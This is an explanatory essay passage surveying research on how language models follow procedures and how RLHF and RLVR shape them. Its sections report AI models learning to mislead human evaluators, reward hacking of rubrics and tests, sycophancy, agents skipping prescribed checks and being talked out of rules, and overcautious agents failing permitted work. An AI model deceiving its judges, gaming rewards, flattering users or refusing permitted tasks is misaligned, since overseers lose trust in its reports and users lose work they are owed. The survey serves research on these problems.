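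The models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misjudged about 27% of the examples, which the paper reports as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1. Results varied widely between models. On the writing tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said it didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person doing this. But no one tested people on the whole set of tasks, and some tasks, such as identifying psychological biases in forum posts, leave room for disagreement. The difficulty of the tasks may therefore explain some of the 40%.

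Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, but it failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks in the main test. Reasoning may have made its judgements more consistent without making it better at applying the concepts.

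### Calculating the right choice and making another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap within single answers. Its test simulates slot machines as coloured buttons with different average payouts. The player has 50 presses and must balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more.

A standard method, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. A common version of the score is

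x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ),

where x̄ₐ is the average payout of button a, nₐ is how often the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player learns more about a button and is unlimited for an untried one, so the method tries every button before it settles on any.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the right button only 21% of the time. The two can differ only when the model has never pressed the right button, so it was avoiding untried buttons immediately after calculating that it should press one.

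When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. Fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by UCB also brought a Gemma model to about UCB's level. The smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion weights, had a different fault. It tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its record of past presses, even if that button gave little reward, much like the driving policies that copy their own last action. Schmied and colleagues did not test any of the leading models of the time.

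### What goes wrong in a 95-step procedure

Choosing among slot machines involves weighing risks. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed any need for judgement by giving models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and each step combines two earlier values. One short example is

S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2, S5 = S4 − S2, S6 = S4 − S2, S7 = S2 + S5.

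If S1 is 8 and S2 is 7, the answer is 8. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, first answered 12. It then worked through all the steps correctly, got 8, and gave 12 as its answer again.

The researchers generated 55,000 such tasks and tested 15 open-weight models. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 63% at 5 steps would imply about 91% per step, and only about 0.02% of 95-step procedures would succeed (0.912^95 ≈ 0.0002). Accuracy must therefore vary widely across combinations of model and task.

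The difficulty of the arithmetic explains part of this. Models scored 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where repeated steps can produce numbers with more than a hundred digits. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% for procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% for procedures of 85 to 95 steps.

Outputs with no readable answer made up 29% of wrong results for 5-step procedures and 43% for 95-step ones. Models also left out more steps as procedures grew longer. Between the shortest and longest procedures, the share of outputs with the right number of visible steps fell by 57 percentage points for one small DeepSeek model and by 21 for Kimi K2.5, a very large model.

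For the ten models that usually showed their work, Panda and colleagues checked every intermediate value. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on five-step procedures to 28% on 95-step ones. But 28% of 95 steps is still about 27 steps in a row without a mistake, so the models could follow a procedure well beyond five steps, though not reliably to the end.

Most first errors were arithmetic mistakes. Losing track of the procedure, for example by using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, accounted for 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. The ten models' average accuracy also fell, from 32% to 22%, when a step could use any of the previous seven values instead of only the latest one.

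The models failed in different ways. The next table gives percentages for five of them across all tasks. The last four columns cover only outputs that showed intermediate values and leave out a few rarer errors, such as using the wrong operation.

| Model | Correct answer | Every step correct | First error: arithmetic | First error: wrong earlier value | First error: skipped a step or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
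| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0 | 47.1 | 35.7 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Magistral Small | 47.2 | 33.5 | 58.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 36.7 | 34.7 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 33.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| Sarvam-30B | 12.1 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 30.7 |

Magistral usually followed the procedure but rounded its numbers. When the researchers allowed each value to be off by 1% instead of 0.1%, the share of steps before its first error rose from 52% to 85%. Sarvam sometimes did all the work correctly but then failed to report the result.

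The prompt may have made such failures more common, because it required all the intermediate steps but also required the output to contain only the answer. The marking program used the first answer it found, which penalised any model that answered before calculating.

The largest models scored highest overall, with gpt-oss-120b at 60%, DeepSeek V3.2 at 57% and Kimi K2.5 at 56%. On some of the easier tasks, where the inputs were between 0 and 1 and each step used only S2 and the latest value, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 97% correctly across all lengths, so a large number of steps was evidently not enough to make it fail. The study did not include any commercial frontier models, which might do better.

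### The Tower of Hanoi and the replies to Apple

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a better-known study that Apple researchers published in June 2025, used puzzles whose solutions get longer as the puzzles get larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

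Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Even when the prompt included the solution algorithm, so that the models only had to execute it, they failed at about the same point.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that some of the failures came from the test. Listing every move for 13 disks would take roughly 82,000 tokens, at about ten tokens per move, but the models could produce only 64,000. Some of the models wrote that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 disks. He also pointed out that another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of characters cross a river in a boat for three, has no solution for six or more pairs. The study had counted these cases as failures.

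The models were already failing at around 8 to 10 disks, where the moves would have fitted within their output limits, so those limits can't explain all the failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test later in 2025 and let models solve the puzzle in stages, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. However, they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

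One wrong move also made the whole solution count as wrong. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete only about 36% of the 10-disk puzzles (0.999^1023). Apple's result therefore shows that the models of early 2025 could not execute a known algorithm reliably over hundreds of steps, which is a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The result is also dated, because the newer models that solved hard Snowflake Sudoku puzzles almost every time must have kept track of a good deal of intermediate information.

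### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, including how it adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. The network works along two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other looks up the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

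When asked how it had added the two numbers, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the one, and add the tens. It did not appear to have access to the method it had used. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way to produce sums when the text gave only the answer. Training a model to predict text would reward both the standard explanation and the correct sum.

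People can be wrong about their own methods too, as Polanyi's cyclist was, and a mistaken description doesn't make the sum wrong. But it can mislead anyone predicting where the method will fail. Someone who believed Claude's description would expect it to add in base 9 by carrying at nine, whereas a table of last digits learned in base 10 would give the wrong digit. GPT-4 is a different model, but something similar may have contributed to its poor scores in base 9.

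An explanation written before the answer can be part of the calculation. When a model writes out a column addition, each digit becomes input for the next step. Even then, the written steps may not determine the result. Gemma, for example, calculated one choice but made another.

### Following procedures at work

Companies write down routine work as standard operating procedures, or SOPs. Two benchmarks with almost the same name test whether agents can follow them. For one of them, *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) had experts at Amazon and elsewhere write 13 procedures for jobs such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and verifying businesses. The agent receives the procedure, the details of a case and a set of simulated software tools that return stored results. It has to call the right tools with the right inputs and reach the correct decision.

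The researchers tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 2,411 tasks. Claude 4 Opus had the best average, 72.4%, but no model was best at everything. The table shows the best result on seven of the procedures and how difficult human experts thought each one was.

| Procedure | Tools available | Difficulty for people (out of 10) | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 6 | 4.3 | 100 |
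| Referral fraud, complex version | 6 | 8.7 | 98 |
| Dangerous goods | 5 | 5.0 | 87 |
| Customer service | 10 | 9.0 | 79 |
| Warehouse inspection | 12 | 4.7 | 69 |
| Content flagging | 4 | 7.7 | 60 |
| Business verification | 8 | 8.3 | 58 |

The experts' ratings did not reliably predict how well agents would perform. The complex fraud procedure has 28 steps and 12 decision points, yet agents succeeded on 84% of its tasks on average. They did far worse at labelling videos for self-driving cars, a procedure with only 8 steps but a much longer text and 26 tools, 20 of them unnecessary. When Nandi and colleagues removed the unnecessary tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on that procedure rose from 21% to 37%.

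The low score for warehouse inspection has another cause. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) found that the simulated barcode checker was faulty, so an agent that followed the procedure faithfully would get the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Agents could score higher by ignoring the checker.

Agents also skipped required tools when the tools worked. Schabert and Peters gave four open-weight models the procedures from SOP-Bench and logged which tools they called. In business verification, the models skipped the prescribed checks in 31 to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Across 12 procedures, such answers made up only 2 to 4.5% of all attempts, so business verification is an extreme case. But a bank that must check a company's records can't accept an answer produced without those checks, even if it is correct.

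When the researchers rewrote the procedures with explicit thresholds, named tools and words such as "MUST", DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%. The share of its correct answers that it reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because the rewritten text contained enough detail for the model to infer some answers.

### Finishing the task or obeying the rules

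The other benchmark, *SOPBench* (2025), includes requests that the agent should refuse. It covers customer service in seven settings, including banks, hotels and libraries, with 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. For example, an agent may have to confirm a customer's identity and balance before making a transfer. Of the 18 models tested, reasoning models such as o4-mini did best, while many other strong models passed only 30 to 50% of the cases. Users could also easily persuade agents to ignore the rules.

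An agent can obey every prohibition by refusing everything, so tests need to measure both how many forbidden requests it blocks and how many permitted ones it completes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) measured both for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the banking tasks, without the rules, the model completed 70% of permitted requests and blocked 65% of forbidden ones. With the rules in its prompt, it blocked every forbidden request but completed only 58% of permitted ones.

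The model became more cautious as more rules applied. Across all seven services, its success rate on permitted tasks fell from 87% where few rules applied to 18% where many did (the number of rules ranged from 1 to 17). Tasks with more rules probably also require more work, so excessive caution may not explain the whole drop. Even so, an 18% success rate on permitted tasks is too low for practical use, however many rules apply.

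Newer models are better at completing agent tasks, but still not dependable. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of general agent work, gave each model three attempts at every task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the tasks at least once and 75.2% all three times, compared with 80.8% and 70.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The share solved at least once rose by 10.5 percentage points, more than twice the 4.4-point rise in the share solved every time.

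### Do the remedies give a system the skill?

Writing down every intermediate value helps a model keep track of where it is in a procedure, because it can read the value later instead of working it out again. But this uses more tokens, and the model can make a mistake each time it writes a value.

For exact calculations, running code is much better than having the model do the arithmetic itself. A program of about twenty lines correctly computed every 95-step procedure, and a model that can translate the procedure into such a program doesn't need to do any arithmetic. The model can still misread the instructions, and some steps can't be turned into code. For example, no simple program can decide whether two identical taxi fares are a mistake or a return trip.

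Software can also control the order of the steps. In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters compared giving the agent the whole procedure with having a server release one step at a time. Releasing the steps one at a time raised the share of runs that called at least half of the expected tools from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. Correct answers that bypassed the procedure almost disappeared.

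The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, benefited most. It reached the correct answer by following the procedure in 67.5% of cases, up from 61.0%, but about two-thirds of that gain came from cases where it had previously reached the right answer by a shortcut. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of overall accuracy, and the method cost two to three times as much. The method also worked badly for some procedures with many branches, where an agent benefits from seeing what comes later. When the researchers counted only runs that called every expected tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse with the server than without it.

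A server also repeats any mistake in the procedure. In an early version of the customer service procedure, the test for whether to escalate a complaint came before the test for whether it was already resolved, so agents escalated complaints that needed no further action. An agent with the whole text might notice such a mistake.

Automatic checks give the agent more freedom, since they intervene only when an action would break a rule. In the banking tasks of *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, such checks blocked all forbidden requests while the agent completed 70% of the permitted ones, as many as it had without rules. A second language model acting as the judge also blocked all forbidden requests, but the agent then completed only 42% of the permitted ones. The benchmark's rules were already in a structured form that software could convert into checks. A firm would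 first have to put its own policy into that form.

Whether a system with such aids has the skill depends on who updates them when the procedure changes. As with a manual, it seems fair to judge an agent together with its tools. If the finance department changes how it treats refunds and the agent correctly rewrites its own matching program, the agent and its tools have the skill. If an engineer has to rewrite the steps and checks every time, much of the skill belongs to the engineer, and the system can reliably follow only the current rules. The experiments with step-by-step delivery and rule checks did not test whether an agent could make such updates, because people or separate software prepared the steps and checks in advance.

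## What do human preference judgements teach?

Preference judgements teach a system which results people like better, but not how to produce them. The system must already have a method or find one by trial and error. Training on preferences works well when people can easily see which result is better. Otherwise, it can make the system better at winning approval without making it better at the task.

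### From comparisons to a trained model

Engineers usually start RLHF with a language model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They fit a reward model to people's choices between its responses, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each response a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

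P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose a manager compares two expense reports. Report A groups the open questions by employee, and report B lists them by date. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the formula gives a 69% chance that the manager will choose A. If the manager chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the manager chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and training pushes the scores the other way more than twice as hard. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change the probability or the loss.

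The language model's training then maximises E[r] − β · D, the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. In theory, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Training can turn a mild preference into nearly uniform behaviour. If the starting model writes reports like A 20% of the time and reports like B otherwise, training raises the share of A to 55% at β = 0.5 and to 99.9% at β = 0.1, although the reward model predicts that people would choose A only 69% of the time.

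The formula also multiplies the starting model's existing probabilities. If that model almost never writes a correct report, there will be hardly any correct reports for people to choose or for training to reinforce.

### A backflip and an assistant

A system that can practise may learn a skill that nobody has demonstrated. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It would be hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, or to write a formula that rewards one, so the researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

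For each pair, a person could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The 900 answers therefore contained at most 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. These answers specified the goal, and the robot found the movements by practising in the simulator while the reward model scored its attempts.

The reward model must be able to represent what people care about. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same simulated robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed to teach this, because it could not count the rotations.

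In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's responses, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, falling to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a document (21% compared with 41%).

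The small model is unlikely to have contained more knowledge than the large one. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, while InstructGPT had learned to answer requests, which is what the contractors were judging. Training on demonstrations alone accounted for part of InstructGPT's improvement. The preference stage added more, but it lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation until the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text back in. These results broadly fit Lambert's description of preference training as largely changing style, with a smaller gain in capability.

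### Why more training can lower quality

A reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, partly because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements they had not been trained on.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is heavily optimised against such an imperfect judge. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the gold model rose and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model kept improving.

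They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the divergence D from the starting model, the gain in gold score was approximately

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers (d = 3) would keep only three-quarters of that gain. The researchers chose the shape of the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

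Some of the shortfall comes from luck. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it, and choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for both. If the scoring errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Errors of this kind would only slow the improvement, however, and Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

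Larger reward models made the decline less steep, and more comparisons generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the settings. Removing the reward model and training the language model directly on the comparisons does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these direct methods.

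A better remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of what the model currently produces, much as DAgger collects corrections in the situations a learner reaches. When Christiano's group collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

New comparisons help only if people choose the better result. Gao's experiment could not test this, because the gold model was right by definition. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

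### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to deceive their judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who had used Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

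The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from general human preferences on the public site Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. The table shows how evaluators' judgements changed after training. The last two columns give the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
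|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so they were not trying less hard. With the task-specific reward, their judgements were worse than chance, at 58.5% wrong.

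After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The model's attempt at the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

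In the programming experiment, rewards came from tests rather than directly from human judgements, because there were too few judgements to train a reward model. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, in imitation of evaluators who typically wrote two or three simple ones. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The fault therefore seems to lie in superficial checking, whether by a person or a program.

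Both models had only 7 billion weights, and no one appears to have published a replication with much stronger models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but people might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

### How much sycophancy comes from preferences?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that users' approval failed to reveal. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before launch, automated tests had gone well, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it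 within days. OpenAI thinks several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen. If responses that agree with a user's false belief tend to earn more reward than responses that correct it, optimisation makes agreement more common, as it did with report A above. The effect is small if the starting model almost always corrects the user.

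Whether people reward agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how agreeable the responses were in three collections of human comparisons. In one from Anthropic, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a collection with annotators from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

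Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. The preference stage raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

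This is good evidence about those models, but they had 3 to 8 billion weights and learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF on users' ratings might have a larger effect. Developers also take some fine-tuning examples from existing models, and these examples could pass on sycophancy that the existing models learned from preference training.

Removing flattering responses from preference data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on comparisons without blatant sycophancy can still make a model more sycophantic. In pairs where exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

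Training for a pleasant manner can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated false beliefs.

One possible remedy is to label each training example with its evaluator's strictness, then run the trained model with the label for a strict evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), this raised accuracy on a sycophancy test from 51.5% to 73.8%, but it failed in three of the nine training runs.

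### Rubrics, critiques and model judges

A rubric replaces an overall impression with separate criteria. A rubric for an expense report might award five points if every match has a receipt and two if the report names the approver, and deduct four if it presents any guess as fact. A report that earned all seven points but contained such a guess would score (7 − 4)/7, or 43%.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses this kind of scoring for 5,000 cases, with rubrics written by experts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the cases for training and kept 1,000 for testing, with a language model applying the criteria. The experts therefore set the criteria once and don't have to judge every attempt.

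Rubrics have loopholes too, because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than everything it should leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used medical rubrics for training in which 90% of the criteria rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded leaving something out. The paper found the same patterns of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, on HealthBench, though they were weaker. This fits HealthBench's larger share of criteria about what to leave out (22.5%).

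Training on specific criteria can still work better than training on predicted human preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared the two. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, greatly raised scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge chooses the better of two responses, but lowered them on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response obeys explicit instructions. Training with checklists did better on most tests, although Skywork was much better at predicting preferences. Evidently, a reward model can predict people's choices well and still work poorly for training a model to do the task.

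*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, reports a similar problem. Scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse when a reward model was applied to varied tasks that it could not score reliably. The final recipe uses simpler requests and a length penalty, mainly to make answers concise and helpful.

A written critique can contain what a ranking leaves out, such as "the second taxi fare is the return journey, so remove the warning". In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person criticises a model's answer and the model writes several revisions. The researchers then select the revision that best reflects the criticism and fine-tune the model on it. But the model has to be able to act on the advice, much as Polanyi argued that human pupils must. When the task was to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the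 time, the next largest 8.7% and the smallest 1%.

Using a language model as the judge saves human time but makes the judge's instructions very important. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges that played down those values. The researchers picked values likely to have this effect, so typical instructions would probably do less harm.

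### When can raters tell good work from bad?

Human judgement teaches skill best when a good result is easy to recognise, even if it is hard to produce. It can then work better than an exact score. In the driving game Enduro, a system that learns from the game's score struggles to discover overtaking through random exploration. Christiano's raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the system that learned from them did better. The same method failed on the first level of the game Q*bert, possibly because the short clips shown to raters were too confusing to judge.

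Expert feedback helps more with clear mistakes than with borderline cases. *CARF* (2026) describes a model that screens scientific studies for inclusion in a review. A version trained without expert feedback wrongly included some studies. The version trained with feedback excluded 68% of those that were clearly ineligible and 50% of the ambiguous ones. These figures leave out any new mistakes the second version made, so they don't show how much better it was overall.

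Raters may also fail because they lack time. Three to five people, working without a time limit, supplied the correct answer to each question in Wen's reading test. People could therefore answer the questions, but they were much less reliable with only three minutes and a persuasive argument in front of them.

A manager who ranks finished expense reports can teach a system to group its questions sensibly and explain them clearly. Teaching it to match charges correctly would take much longer, because the manager would have to check the receipts behind each report. Even a careful manager can't tell whether a second taxi fare is a double charge until the employee says whether there was a return journey.

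## What does practice with checked results add?

Practice with checked results makes a language model much more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time. There is less evidence that it teaches procedures the model could never carry out before, though detailed feedback and long training seem to help. Some recent models also get better at an unfamiliar task by taking notes as they practise, with no change to their weights.

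### How RLVR works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a set of questions and a program that can check the answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, say eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
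4. It adjusts the weights to make the answers that beat the average more probable and the others less probable.

In GRPO, a widely used version, answer yᵢ with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and the weights move roughly in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

If two of the eight answers are correct, each scores +1.73 and each wrong answer scores −0.58. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient, ∇ log π, but someone else supplies the answers and they all count equally. RLVR therefore trains the model to copy its own work selectively. Because the program checks only the final answer, a bad step in a solution that reaches the correct answer becomes more probable along with the good steps.

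If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 34% of groups of eight, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand does so in fewer than 1% of groups.

### Does RLVR only sharpen the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts at each problem, with one success enough to count it as solved (pass@k).

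Suppose a test has ten problems and the base model solves each one with probability 0.05. Training then raises that probability to 0.95 on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 18 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 40% | 60% | 99% |
| Trained model | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful when only the first answer counts, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model could occasionally solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves. By contrast, they found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could extend that range.

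Success in one of many attempts can also be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue's group therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand and also tested programming, where a guess rarely passes.

If training only sharpens the base model's preferences, the same benefit should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by choosing whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is greater than 1. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose α is 2, one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. At the equivalent temperature of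 0.5, the model would choose the second opening 69% of the time, because its total probability is 0.6 and 0.6² is larger than 0.4². Sharpening whole answers favours the first opening, because 0.4² is 0.16 and three times 0.2² is only 0.12.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide whether to keep the new one. It uses no checker. On a standard set of mathematics problems it came close to GRPO, and on some tasks outside mathematics, including programming, it did better than a model trained on mathematics with GRPO.

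The method works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied it to recent AIME problems and found no consistent gain over always choosing the base model's most probable token. Their base model, Qwen3-4B, got 10.0% of the problems right on the first attempt, and RLVR raised this to 19.3%. To find out where the improvement came from, they generated answers with the base model but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. The table gives percentages for 120 problems.

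| Who writes the answer | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token where they disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just starting with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35%. The word probably leads the base model to use a style of working it had already learned, in which it reasons through a problem before calculating, since one word is unlikely to teach any mathematics.

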